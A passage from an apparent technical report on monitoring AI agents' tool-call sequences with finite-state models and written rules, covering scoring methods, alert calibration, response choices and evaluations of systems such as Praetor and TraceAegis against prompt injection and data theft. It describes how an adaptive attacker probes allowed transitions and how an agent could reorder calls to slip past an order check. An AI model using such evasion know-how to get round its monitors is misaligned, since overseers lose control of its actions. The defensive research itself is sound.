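- **Condition or obligation:** "Confirm before any refund" doesn't require a refund or a confirmation to take place. With U instead of W, the formula would reject every session without a confirmation, including those without a refund. The ready-made `Before` test in *AgentLTL* has a similar trap, because it fails if either call is absent.
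- **Once or every time:** In the three-state machine above, one "yes" covers all later refunds. If each refund needs its own confirmation, `issue_refund` must lead from "confirmed" back to "waiting". `Before` would miss this violation too, because it compares only the first occurrence of each call.
- **The end of the session:** In LTLf, X φ is false at the last step because no next step exists. A careless formula for "after a refund, the next refund needs a new confirmation" can therefore reject any session that ends with its refund.
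- **The scope of a session:** An agent that asks for confirmation often ends its run there, and the customer's "yes" starts a new session. The monitor has to carry the state over, or it will forget what the customer agreed to.

To find such mistakes, a rule's author can write at least three short test sessions: one that follows the rule, one that breaks it, and one in which it never applies.

*MANTRA* automates part of this work for benchmark tasks. A language model reads a section of a policy manual and invents a scenario with specific values. It then writes checks for that scenario, such as a required call or a forbidden order. Separately, it describes the same section as a world model, which lists each tool's conditions and effects. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical constraints, then searches for traces of up to 16 calls that one description accepts and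 the other rejects. For example, a trace may pass all the checks but call a tool when its conditions in the world model aren't met. A language model judges which description is wrong and proposes a repair, for up to five rounds.

Of 703 draft cases, 297 passed this process and 285 remained after the researchers inspected them, a yield of 41%. The yield ranged from 26% for a cabin-safety manual of 16,644 words to 71% for the airline policy. Some rejected drafts may have been correct, because the researchers didn't review the remaining conflicts. The problems in the 12 cases they removed by hand included checks that required an exact string. They found no case in which the checks and the world model contained the same invention. That is encouraging, but the same language model, GPT 5.4, generated both, so they could still share a misreading that the solver can't detect.

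In tests of six language models with the finished checks, 76% of the 10,895 failures involved a missing call, either one the policy required or one that had to come before or after another call. Written rules are useful for catching these omissions because learned models that use only the last call sometimes fail to detect them.

### What the rules cost to write

The cost depends mostly on how much behaviour each written model covers:

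| System | What somebody must provide | How the researchers obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Concordat | the states in which each tool is available | from tau-bench's labels for tools, with about 120 lines of code |
| CORE | a finite-state model for every task | manual verification for each prompt |
| *AgentLTL* | weighted rules for each procedure | automatic generation from correct runs |
| ContrAgent | contracts for each domain | drafts from a language model, then human review |
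| *MANTRA* | a policy manual and a list of tools | automatic drafting and cross-checking, then human inspection |

A rule such as "no change without a yes" covers all 50 airline tasks. CORE needs a new model for each prompt (about 140 for its tests), so it suits a fixed test set better than a live agent whose users can ask for anything. The checks from *MANTRA* are also specific to particular scenarios and would need rewriting before they could monitor live sessions. ContrAgent's contracts are more general, but its library for tau2-bench contains only the 37 rules that software can check from tool names, arguments and order. It leaves out rules that depend on facts in the database, such as whether a ticket is refundable.

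Most operators can't generate the rules automatically from correct runs, because that requires a program that already implements the correct procedure. Domain experts would have to write the rules instead. The *AgentLTL* paper leaves the difficulty of that work and the effect of the experts' mistakes to future research.

### Combining rules with a learned baseline

The simplest combination runs both models and keeps their results separate. A broken rule is a reason to block a call if the rule is correct, while an unfamiliar sequence usually needs only a closer look. A single merged model would accept the same sessions but wouldn't show which part rejected a call.

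Operators can also use written rules to filter the recorded sessions before training. For the support agent, the rule that a ticket must come before a customer's record would remove the ten file-update sessions. The learned model would then have no transition from the start to `read_customer_record`, so it would reject the first call of the session that emailed a customer record.

The operator may still want the agent to update files after reading a ticket. Since no recorded session does this, somebody has to add the path by hand. A last-call model would then let an emailed customer record through again. A second written rule closes the gap:

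G(read_customer_record → G ¬send_email)

The rule forbids email for the rest of the session once the agent has opened a record, which a check limited to a fixed window of calls cannot enforce. However, it would also block a legitimate email to the customer whose record the agent has just updated.

An operator can also generate sequences that break the rules and use them as the negative examples that the learning algorithm, RPNI, requires.

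The rules can also be learned from recorded attacks. Xiao and colleagues derived contracts from prompt-injection attacks in AgentDojo, including the attackers' addresses and the unsafe actions. These contracts reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 1.7%, compared with 5.3% for contracts written without knowledge of the attacks. But the researchers tested the learned contracts on the same attacks they were derived from, so the 1.7% is weak evidence of how well they would stop new ones. The contracts written without knowledge of the attacks also had an advantage, because their lists of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. An operator who derives rules from incidents should test them on later incidents and have someone review each rule before it is enforced.

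## Scoring a session and deciding how to respond

A written rule gives a yes or no for each session. A learned model can also show where a session left the normal paths, how little would have to change for it to fit, and how unlikely its calls were. These scores respond to different things, which is easy to see with two of the support agent's recorded sessions and two new ones:

| Session | Calls | Times recorded |
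|---|---|---|
| Ticket reply | `read_ticket`, `write_summary`, `send_email`, `close_ticket` | 60 |
| File update | `read_customer_record`, `write_summary`, `close_ticket` | 10 |
| Emailed record | `read_customer_record`, `write_summary`, `send_email`, `close_ticket` | 0 |
| Skipped summary | `read_ticket`, `send_email`, `close_ticket` | 0 |

### Accept or reject, and replay fitness

The coarsest score is whether δ*(q₀, a₁…a_T) is defined, where T is the number of calls in the session. The last-call model accepts the first three sessions and rejects the session with the skipped summary at its second call.

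Replay fitness adds how far the session got:

fitness = k/T

Here k is the number of calls before the first missing transition. The skipped summary scores 1/3 and the other sessions score 1. Fitness depends heavily on where the deviation occurs. In a session of 20 calls, one missing transition at the second call gives a fitness of 0.05, while one at the last call gives 0.95, even if the last call is the harmful one.

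A common variant continues after a missing transition and counts all the valid ones. This is simple with a last-call model because each symbol has its own state. After the unexpected email, the monitor moves to the state `send_email`, where `close_ticket` is a valid next call, so the session with the skipped summary scores 2/3. Cho and colleagues seem to have used this variant in at least one test. When they replaced 10% of the symbols in SWE-agent's runs with random ones, fitness fell only to 0.818. Those runs average 87 symbols, so the first missing transition should usually have come near the start, and stopping there should have given a much lower score.

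### Token-based replay

Process mining has an older measure for Petri nets, which are models that can represent parallel steps. A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and each activity consumes tokens from the places before it and produces tokens in the places after it. The support agent's model becomes a Petri net if each state is a place and a token marks the current state.

If a call needs a token that isn't there, the software adds an artificial one and counts it as missing. After the last call, it consumes a token from the final place, here `close_ticket`, and counts any tokens left over. With p tokens produced, c consumed, m missing and r remaining:

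fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

In the session that skips the summary, the replay starts with one token and each of the three calls produces another, so p = 4. The three calls and the final step each consume one, so c = 4. The email call requires a token in `write_summary`, which is empty, so m = 1. The token that `read_ticket` produced is left over, so r = 1. These counts give a fitness of 0.75.

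Unlike replay fitness, token-based fitness penalises unfinished sessions. A session that stops after `write_summary` has a replay fitness of 1 but a token-based fitness of 0.67, because the final place is empty and one token remains elsewhere. However, leftover tokens can hide later deviations. If the agent sends the email before writing the summary, the summary uses the token left in `read_ticket` and adds no penalty.

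### Alignment

An alignment is the cheapest set of edits that turns the trace into a complete path through the model. One edit adds a call that the model expected, and the other removes a call that it didn't. If every edit costs 1, a common score is:

fitness = 1 − cost/(T + L)

L is the length of the shortest complete path. The denominator is the number of edits in the worst case, which removes every call in the session and adds the shortest complete path. The session that skipped the summary needs one edit, adding `write_summary`. The shortest path has three calls, so the fitness is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

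The edit is often more useful than the score, because a reviewer can check a specific problem such as "`write_summary` missing before `send_email`". An operator can also assign different penalties to different edits. With equal penalties, a session with a harmless second search scores 0.89, close to the score for the skipped summary. If the penalty is 10 for a missing summary or identity check and 1 for an extra search, the two scores are further apart.

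A program finds the edits with the lowest total weight by searching over pairs of a position in the trace and a state in the model. A 45-call session has 46 positions, so a 43-state model gives 46 × 43 = 1,978 pairs, which is a small search. The search works best on finished sessions, because in a live session the agent may still make the call that seems to be missing.

### Surprise

The scores so far treat every permitted transition alike. Surprise also uses how often each one occurred. If C(q, a) is the number of times call a followed state q in the recordings, the model estimates the probability of the call as P(a | q) = C(q, a)/Σ C(q, a′), where the sum covers every call a′ that followed q. The surprise of a session is the average number of bits per call:

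surprise = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(aₜ | qₜ)

A call with probability 1 adds nothing, one with probability 1/2 adds one bit, and one with probability 1/10 adds 3.32 bits. For the three sessions that the model accepts:

| Session | Probability of each call | Total bits | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reply | 0.90, 0.67, 0.90, 1 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| File update | 0.10, 1, 0.10 | 6.64 | 2.21 |
| Emailed record | 0.10, 1, 0.90, 1 | 3.47 | 0.87 |

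The legitimate file update scores as much more unusual than the session that emails a customer's record. Both begin with the same rare call, so the difference comes from what follows the summary. The state `write_summary` combines 90 summaries of tickets with 10 of customer records, and an email followed 90 of those 100 summaries. An email therefore adds only 0.15 bits to the score, while correctly closing the file without one adds 3.32 bits.

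Including the previous call in the state is enough to reject the emailed record, and it also corrects the score of the file update. That score drops to 1.11 bits per call because only the update's first call is still unusual. Even with better states, surprise measures how rare a session is, and a rare session may be harmless.

### What smoothing changes

A missing transition has a probability of 0 and therefore infinite surprise. To keep the score finite, Cho and colleagues use Lidstone smoothing, which adds a small count α to every possible call:

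P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + α)/(Σ C(q, a′) + α|A|)

|A| is the number of symbols, six for the support agent. With their choice of α = 1, the chance of an email straight after `read_ticket` becomes 1/96, or 6.6 bits. The four sessions now have these scores:

| Session | Accepted | Replay fitness | Token-based | Alignment | Surprise | Smoothed surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket reply | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
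| File update | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.21 | 2.36 |
| Emailed record | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Skipped summary | no | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.83 | infinite | 2.29 |

With smoothing, the emailed record still scores below the file update, and now so does the skipped summary, even though it contains a transition that never occurred. With α = 0.01, the skipped summary rises to 4.43 and the file update falls back to 2.22, so the ranking depends on the choice of α. It's safer to record missing transitions separately and use surprise only to rank the sessions that the model accepts.

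Averaging also hides a single surprising call in a long session. One call with a surprise of 6.6 bits adds only about 0.14 bits to the average of a 46-call session. An operator should therefore store the highest surprise of any single call as well as the average.

### Predicting failed tasks

Cho and colleagues tested whether their models' scores can predict that an agent will fail its task. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. They calculated the held-out AUROC using only the 20% of runs not used in training.

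Replay fitness alone had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance, because nearly every run could be replayed to the end on the models whether or not the agent succeeded. The researchers then trained a classifier on many features, including each state's share of visits, message lengths and error rates. Five more features were based on surprise: the average, the maximum, the change from the first half of the run to the second, the lowest transition probability and the share of very surprising steps. The classifier's held-out AUROC ranged from 0.703 on a synthetic coding dataset to 0.941 for the telecom support agent, and was 0.799 for SWE-agent.

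The paper's main text attributes the 0.941 to the surprise features, but the classifier also used message lengths and error rates, which a trace of tool names doesn't contain. In another comparison, on SWE-agent, a score based on transition surprise alone had an AUROC of 0.452, a score that compared each run's likelihood under models of successful and failed runs reached 0.626, and a classifier with the full set of per-state features reached 0.813. For the telecom agent, a small neural network reached 0.962 in cross-validation with just symbol counts, run length and entropy, and 0.969 with the per-state features. The finite-state model helped in most of these comparisons, but often only a little.

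ATBench is the most relevant dataset for a security monitor because its labels mark whether a run was safe rather than whether it succeeded. The classifier reached a held-out AUROC of 0.894 on it. Training the classifier required roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe runs, but few operators have hundreds of labelled unsafe sessions from their own agent.

### Stopping runs early

The SWE-agent monitor described at the start of the report had an F1 score of 0.904. So many runs failed that flagging every run would have scored higher, at 0.914.

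The monitor's precision (the share of flagged runs that fail) was 85.9%, and its recall (the share of failing runs it flags) was 95.5%. Out of 1,000 runs, 843 would fail, and the monitor would flag about 805 of them. It would also flag about 132 of the 157 runs that would succeed. An operator who ended every flagged run would save about two-thirds of the cost of those runs but lose 84% of all successful runs.

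Ending a run early makes sense only when c > (1 − p)v, where c is the cost of finishing the run, p is its probability of failing, and v is the value of a success. For the flagged runs, finishing would have to cost more than 14.1% of the value of a success. Without a monitor, the threshold would be 15.7%, so the flag barely changes the decision.

Cho and colleagues also report a stricter rule that flags a run only when its cycle rate, a measure of how much it loops, exceeds 0.885. This rule had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 45.1%. By the same arithmetic, it would flag about 11% of successful runs, which is far better than 84% but higher than the near-zero false-alarm rate they describe. These figures seem to come from finished runs, so a live version could do worse.

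### Warnings with a false-alarm budget

A more careful test of early warning first limits false alarms, then counts how many failures the monitor catches. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this on four benchmarks of agent tasks. After each step, a recurrent neural network estimates the probability that the run will end in failure within H more steps. The researchers trained it on finished runs labeled as successes or failures, so nobody had to label individual steps. The network uses the arguments and results of calls as well as tool names.

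The monitor raises an alert the first time the risk reaches a threshold, so a successful run causes a false alarm if its highest risk reaches that value. Huang and colleagues therefore took n successful runs that they hadn't used for training, sorted them by highest risk, and set the threshold just above the k-th smallest value:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. α is the share of successful runs that they allow to trigger an alert, which they set to 10%. The guarantee holds on average across many possible calibration sets, and it assumes that future successful runs resemble the calibration runs.

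The table gives results for the shortest horizon and for eventual failure (H = ∞). Lead is the average share of a failed run remaining at the first alert, counting missed failures as zero.

| Benchmark | H | False alarms | Failures caught | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (web tasks) | 3 | 7.4% | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| | ∞ | 9.1% | 65.7% | 40.1% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 3 | 12.3% | 99.7% | 16.5% |
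| | ∞ | 10.8% | 87.8% | 55.3% |
| SkillsBench (varied tasks) | 3 | 9.0% | 74.1% | 5.9% |
| | ∞ | 10.1% | 69.6% | 56.0% |
| TerminalBench (command line) | 3 | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22.4% |
| | ∞ | 10.9% | 87.9% | 62.3% |

This monitor is much more useful than the SWE-agent one because it caught most failures and flagged only about one in ten successful runs. On WebArena, the short horizon leaves little time to act, since runs average about nine steps and a lead of 3.5% is a fraction of one step. On τ²-Bench, false alarms exceeded the 10% budget at every horizon. Every task in the test also appeared in the training data, and according to the paper, performance on unseen tasks and agents has not been measured.

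Warnings came later when a network received only tool names and result statuses. On τ²-Bench with H = 3, this network caught 89.2% of failures, but its lead was 5.7%, compared with 16.5% for the main network. This suggests that the text of arguments and results contains much of the early evidence, though the comparison isn't entirely fair because the limited network made three passes through its training data and the main one made 24.

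### When a finite-state score is too coarse

Huang and colleagues also built a finite-state model from their data. Its symbols are 16 or 32 event types that the network learned, and each state has a failure risk. On τ²-Bench with H = 3, this model alone caught 99.6% of failures with 8.7% false alarms, about as well as the network. On WebArena it never raised an alert at any horizon.

This happens because a model with few states produces few different scores. WebArena had 136 successful calibration runs, so k was 124 and at most 12 runs could lie above the threshold. But between 15 and 62 of those runs passed through the state with the highest risk. The threshold therefore had to be above that state's risk, so no state could reach it.

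The same happens with the support agent. Suppose its operator calibrates a surprise alert on 100 new sessions with the usual mix and a 10% budget, so that k = 91. Each of the ten file-update sessions has its highest running average, 3.32 bits, at the first call. The 90 ticket sessions stay below 1 bit. The 91st smallest value is therefore 3.32, and the operator sets the threshold just above it. The session with the emailed record begins with the same call and also peaks at 3.32, so it raises no alert. To avoid this, the operator can calibrate file updates separately, accept more false alarms, or use states with more history.

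Adding a written rule to the state is another way to include history. In one τ²-Bench model, Huang and colleagues tracked whether the agent had followed a rule to read something between any two changes. Among histories that reached the same learned state, the risk of failing within three steps was 9.8% if the agent was ready to make another change, 15.8% if it still had to read something first, and 30.8% if it had already broken the rule.

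Task failure and rule-breaking are separate questions, though. The researchers checked 359 runs of a retail agent against five store policies, such as cancelling only pending orders. They found violations in 19 of the 94 failed runs and 21 of the 265 successful ones. An ideal failure warning would not have flagged those 21 successful runs.

### Choosing a response

A score only matters if it leads to a decision. There are five usual responses, in order of how much they interfere with the agent:

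| Response | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Log the deviation | doesn't disturb the agent and collects data for setting thresholds | nobody may look until after the harm |
| Alert a reviewer | a person can consider the context while the agent works | the call has already run, and review takes time |
| Ask a person first | prevents the call until somebody decides | causes delay, and busy people may approve out of habit |
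| Block the call | prevents it within milliseconds, at any hour | a false alarm can make a legitimate task fail |
| End the session | prevents all further calls | may leave a job half done |

The response should depend on what the call can do as well as on the score. If the support agent searches the knowledge base twice in a row, the model has no transition for the second search, but the search only reads help articles, so a log entry is enough. If the agent skips the summary and sends an email, that transition is also missing from the model, but nobody can take back a sent email, so blocking the call makes sense if normal sessions rarely trigger the block.

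High surprise is a weaker reason to intervene. The operator could log it or alert a reviewer, depending on how many alerts the reviewers can handle, but blocking on high surprise would stop the agent's legitimate file updates. The emailed record needs a different check, such as a state with more history or a written rule. If that check flags it, asking a person is reasonable, because the agent may be writing to the customer whose file it has just changed.

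It is best to end a session only when there is strong evidence of an attack, calls are repeatedly blocked, or a runaway loop costs more than the result is worth. Stopping an agent partway can leave a job unfinished, such as a refund that was issued but not recorded, so the operator should decide in advance who will take over.

### Running the check live

Like Dang's gateway, a live monitor needs one pointer per session and one lookup per call. To track surprise, it also keeps a running total in bits and a count of calls. Lookups are so fast that Cho and colleagues replayed whole traces in 0.003 to 0.015 milliseconds. Dang's check, which also examines arguments, is slower.

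Dang's pointer moves when a call runs and stays where it is when a call is blocked, and the same principle covers the other responses. If the monitor only logs or alerts, the call runs, so the pointer has to move even though the model has no transition for that call. If a person has to approve the call, the pointer moves only once they approve it.

If the pointer stayed at `read_ticket` after an unexpected `send_email`, the monitor would also flag the normal `close_ticket` that followed. A last-call model can move to the `send_email` state. A model with longer histories may have no state for this combination of calls. It can fall back to the known state that shares the most recent calls, but it then loses some history.

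A call can also fail after the monitor has forwarded it. If `write_summary` returns an error and the pointer moves anyway, the agent can send an email without a summary. The monitor should either wait for the result before it moves the pointer or use separate symbols for success and failure. It also has to handle calls from the same session one at a time, because two simultaneous lookups could start from the same state, and neither would account for the other call.

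After a block, a specific error message such as "write a summary first" helps an agent that made an honest mistake, but it also helps one that is following a planted instruction. That agent can write a summary and then send the same email to the same outside address. The calls are then in an allowed order, so only an argument guard or a reviewer could catch the email. The monitor should therefore record the block, alert a reviewer if the agent later makes the same call successfully, and end the session after a fixed number of blocks.

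## Testing the monitor before relying on it

Before an operator lets a monitor block calls, two rates matter: how many normal sessions it would interrupt and how many harmful ones it would miss. The recordings behind the model can't supply either rate. The model fits nearly all of those sessions because it came from them, and they should contain no attacks. A practical test has six steps:

1. Set aside the most recent normal sessions and build the model from the older ones.
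2. Fix the model, thresholds and responses before looking at the sessions set aside.
3. Make small changes to real traces and count how many the monitor notices.
4. Run the agent in a sandbox with realistic faults and attacks, with and without the monitor.
5. Let the monitor watch live sessions without blocking anything.
6. Report each rate with its number of trials and an interval.

### Holding out normal sessions

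Splitting by date matters because the monitor will check sessions that come after the ones it was built from. A random split puts sessions from the same week and the same prompt version on both sides, which makes the test too easy. Cho and colleagues repeated a random 80/20 split five times and got the same number of states each time. This suggests that the size of their model depends little on which runs are sampled, but it doesn't show how well the model would fit later runs.

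Tasks can cause the same problem. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, trained a neural network to separate normal sessions from attacked ones in RAS-Eval, a security benchmark with 80 tasks. In one version, the same tasks could appear in the training and test data, and in the other they could not:

| Information used | AUROC, tasks shared | AUROC, tasks kept apart |
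|---|---|---|
| Tool names, argument fingerprints and response lengths | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Each task uses its own few tools, so the network could recognise a task it had already seen under attack. A finite-state model built only from normal sessions can't learn which tasks were attacked, but it will still fit familiar tasks better than new ones. If the operator expects new kinds of work, a second held-out set should contain only tasks missing from the training data.

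Normal and attacked sessions should also come from the same agent and the same language model. Otherwise, a detector could score well partly by recognising which language model produced a session. In RAS-Eval, the normal sessions come from eight language models, while all the attacks target just one. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, report a similar imbalance in their AgentDojo data, where one version of gpt-4o produced 81.3% of the hijacked sessions.

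### Altering real traces

Random sequences are a poor test of the monitor. The support agent's six tools can form 6⁴ = 1,296 sequences of four calls, and the last-call model accepts only four of them. It rejects 99.7% of random four-call sequences, but one of the four it accepts is the sequence that emails a customer record. Shuffled normal sessions are nearly as easy to detect. The four calls of a normal ticket reply have 24 possible orders, and the model accepts only the original.

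Deleted calls are harder to detect. There are four ways to delete one call from the ticket reply session. The model accepts the session without the email, and it also accepts the one that never closes the ticket if sessions may end in any state. It rejects the other two.

Cho and colleagues found the same pattern in real traces. Their models rejected every random trace, as well as the 99.9% or more of shuffled ones mentioned earlier. Deletion was one of five smaller changes that the researchers made to each test trace, one at a time. The table gives the percentage of altered traces that the models rejected:

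| Dataset | Replace one symbol | Insert one | Delete one | Swap two neighbours | Shuffle the last 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (synthetic coding) | 81 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| SWE-agent (software repair) | 87 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 |
| Telecom support | 77 | 96 | 61 | 93 | 100 |
| Airline support | 78 | 90 | 77 | 93 | 97 |
| Retail support | 79 | 92 | 80 | 95 | 100 |
| WebArena (web tasks) | 100 | 96 | 84 | 100 | 68 |
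| AgentNet (computer use) | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |

As with shuffling, the alternation of user and agent messages probably raises the rates for insertions and swaps. In the paper's airline example, the model rejects a swap because the user's reply has to come next. A trace containing only tool names would not show this violation.

A rejection rate below 100% isn't always a failure, because some altered traces are legitimate. For example, deleting `search_kb` from a support session produces a normal ticket reply that occurs 60 times in the recordings. Someone should therefore sort the altered traces into harmful and harmless ones before counting rejections. It also helps to choose changes that matter to the business, such as deleting the identity check or moving a refund ahead of the customer's confirmation, and to report each kind separately. An average over all changes could hide that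 the monitor never rejects a session with a missing identity check.

### Injecting realistic faults

An edited trace doesn't show how the agent would have reacted. A real agent might ignore a planted instruction, or try another approach after being blocked. For the fourth step, the operator therefore runs the agent in a copy of its environment, with test accounts and no access to real customers. The faults should include mistakes, such as skipped approvals and repeated payments, as well as attacks. Some should leave the order of calls unchanged, because a test made up only of order violations would overstate how well an order-checking monitor detects faults in general. In Zavrak's test, tool names and other metadata gave an AUROC of only 0.640 on attacks that altered the inputs or outputs of tools.

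A language model can invent the faults for the test. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) tested a neural network that judges whether a sequence of steps is coherent and fits its task. Advani asked GPT-5 to insert one to three invalid steps into normal sequences, such as closing a music app in the middle of a search for new releases. The network's F1 score was 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on another. It was 0.96 for sequences of two to five steps and 0.87 for those with more than ten.

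Advani acknowledges a risk of circularity, since GPT-5 also generated the validation faults used to set the threshold, and a detector may learn to catch only the kinds of faults GPT-5 generates. The network also caught 86% of 3,802 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems, two outside datasets, which reduces that worry. But neither test set included normal sessions, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Each set of faults needs matching normal sessions so that the test also measures false alarms.

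Every test also needs a few simple baselines, such as a list of permitted tools and a limit on session length. If these catch nearly as many faults as the finite-state model, checking the order of calls adds little to detection.

### Praetor and Aegis under attack

Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a set of simulated agent tasks with five categories of attack. Three of the scenarios have structured workflows: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. Each defence faced 1,000 attempts per category in each scenario, and an attempt counted as a success if the harmful action ran. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that succeeded in these three scenarios:

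| Attack category | No defence | Aegis | Praetor | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | 86.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 78.1 | 12.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Multi-step data theft | 89.5 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tool poisoning | 68.3 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Memory manipulation | 72.8 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 79.0 | 12.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The first column shows that about a fifth of the attacks failed without any defence, so Praetor stopped about 97% of those that would otherwise have succeeded, and Aegis about 84%. Multi-step theft accounts for two-thirds of the gap between the two systems. Without that category, the averages would be 2.8% for Praetor and 7.3% for Aegis. The two tie on direct injection. An operator whose agent can't reach sensitive data would therefore gain less from Praetor than the overall figures suggest.

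Dang also examined why Praetor blocked the attempts at multi-step theft:

| Scenario | Tool absent from the baseline | Tool present, but in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 42% | 58% |
| Operating-system automation | 15% | 85% |
| Database administration | 28% | 72% |

A plain list of permitted tools would have stopped the attempts in the first column. The order check adds most for the operating-system agent. That agent has 45 tools, compared with 15 for the customer-service agent, so an attacker is more likely to find a useful one already on the list. The paper is inconsistent about `read_db`. Dang gives it as an example of an absent tool but also reports that three of the 142 permitted paths in the customer-service model end in it. Dang promises to release the code when the paper is accepted, and the split between the columns is worth rechecking then.

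Checking the order of calls explains only part of the result. When Dang switched off the guard on text arguments, the success rate of tool poisoning rose from 3.0% to 18.5%. One simulated attacker adapted by trying up to 100 calls per target and seeing whether Praetor allowed each one. It found 88% of the transitions available from a given state, including those that led to the most sensitive tools, but succeeded against only 1.2% of targets because the guards rejected most harmful arguments. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors, and only Dang's included adaptive attackers.

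Dang took the attacks from Agent Security Bench but the normal sessions from ToolBench, with 400 for training and 100 for testing. A weakness of this design is that the monitor may have flagged some attacks only because they came from a different benchmark. Dang does not report a false-alarm rate for ordinary Agent Security Bench tasks, which would be the natural comparison.

### TraceAegis on two simulated agents

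Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, TraceAegis-Bench, from the clinic's triage agent and an agent that files purchase requests. It contains 1,300 normal sessions and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal sessions have a new sequence of calls, and the other half have a familiar sequence with the wrong content, for example when the agent refers a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

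The researchers ran TraceAegis with each of five language models and compared it with the same models judging the sessions on their own. Each cell gives precision, then recall:

| Language model | Triage, model alone | Triage, TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.592 / 0.760 | 0.722 / 0.933 | 0.981 / 0.347 | 0.767 / 0.713 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.975 / 0.777 | 0.927 / 0.970 | 0.955 / 0.490 | 0.940 / 0.933 |
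| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 / 0.583 | 0.857 / 0.940 | 0.893 / 0.390 | 0.989 / 0.863 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.875 / 0.818 | 0.918 / 0.967 | 0.966 / 0.753 | 0.883 / 0.930 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.940 / 0.777 | 0.967 / 0.963 | 0.950 / 0.757 | 0.930 / 0.933 |

TraceAegis raised recall in all ten comparisons but lowered precision in five. The published totals imply 300 normal test sessions per agent, so the number of false alarms can be calculated. On the triage agent, GPT-OSS-120B alone flagged 6 of the 300 normal sessions, and TraceAegis with the same model flagged 23. With DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 289 of the 300 abnormal sessions and flagged 10 normal ones. Precision would be lower for an agent that rarely misbehaves, because the tests used equal numbers of normal and abnormal sessions.

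The most relevant result for a finite-state monitor is that TraceAegis caught all 150 new sequences on the purchasing agent, whichever language model it used, probably because its structural check doesn't need one. It caught between 64 and 130 of the 150 sessions with familiar sequences but wrong content.

Differences in session length may have made anomalies easier to detect in the TraceAegis test. On the triage agent, normal sessions average 4.67 calls, those with new sequences 3.41, and those with wrong content 6.63. A simple limit on length might have caught some of the anomalies, but Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis only with language models.

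They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the learned rules about content, F1 on the triage agent fell from 0.948 to 0.892 with GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.965 to 0.908 with DeepSeek-V3. Removing the levels lowered F1 more. Recall stayed near 0.92 without the content rules, even though half of the anomalies had familiar tool-call sequences, so a language model presumably still judged the content without those rules.

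The researchers also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In an authorised sandbox, the company's red team changed the order of the agent's steps or the form of the code it ran. TraceAegis found 132 of 140 sequence anomalies (94.3%) and 14 abnormal instructions among 1,087 tool responses. The test was closer to real use than a benchmark because the agent and its workflow came from production. But the paper doesn't report the number of false alarms, so it doesn't show whether the company's staff could have used the monitor every day.

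### What small samples can show

A monitor that stops every attack in a small test may still miss many attacks in use. A confidence interval shows what share it might plausibly miss. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval contains every true rate reasonably compatible with the test result. If the true rate were at the upper end of the interval, the probability of a result as low as the observed one or lower would be only 2.5%, and if it were at the lower end, the probability of a result as high or higher would also be 2.5%.

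Dang attached data-theft attempts to the beginnings of normal sessions to make 1,000 attack sequences. Only 14 followed an order that Praetor permits, and the argument guards stopped all 14. If the true success rate of such attacks is p, the chance of no successes in 14 trials is (1 − p)¹⁴. Setting this equal to 0.025 gives the upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/14) ≈ 0.232

The result is therefore compatible with a success rate from 0% to 23.2% for the 14 sequences that passed the order check. For all 1,000 sequences, the upper limit is about 0.4%, because the order check stopped the other 986. The wider interval is more relevant to a careful attacker, who would choose a permitted order.

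The same method gives the interval quoted earlier for Praetor's 2 failures in 100 normal tasks. For the upper limit, the chance of two or fewer failures must equal 0.025:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ + 4,950p²(1 − p)⁹⁸ = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.070. For the lower limit, the chance of two or more failures must equal 0.025:

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ − 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025

This gives p ≈ 0.002, so the interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. An operator with 1,000 sessions a day could therefore expect 2 to 70 failed tasks a day. Two might be acceptable, but 70 would probably make people switch the monitor off. By the same method, the 132 detections out of 140 in the red-team exercise are compatible with a true detection rate of about 89% to 97.5%.

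These intervals assume that the trials are independent. Suppose 1,000 attack attempts are small variations on 20 templates, and the monitor stops either all the variations of a template or none. If no attack succeeds, the interval should be calculated from 0 out of 20, which gives an upper limit of 17% rather than 0.4%. The red team's 140 anomalies came from only two kinds of change, so the interval for them is probably too narrow as well. An operator should report the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of attempts.

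### How far published results carry over

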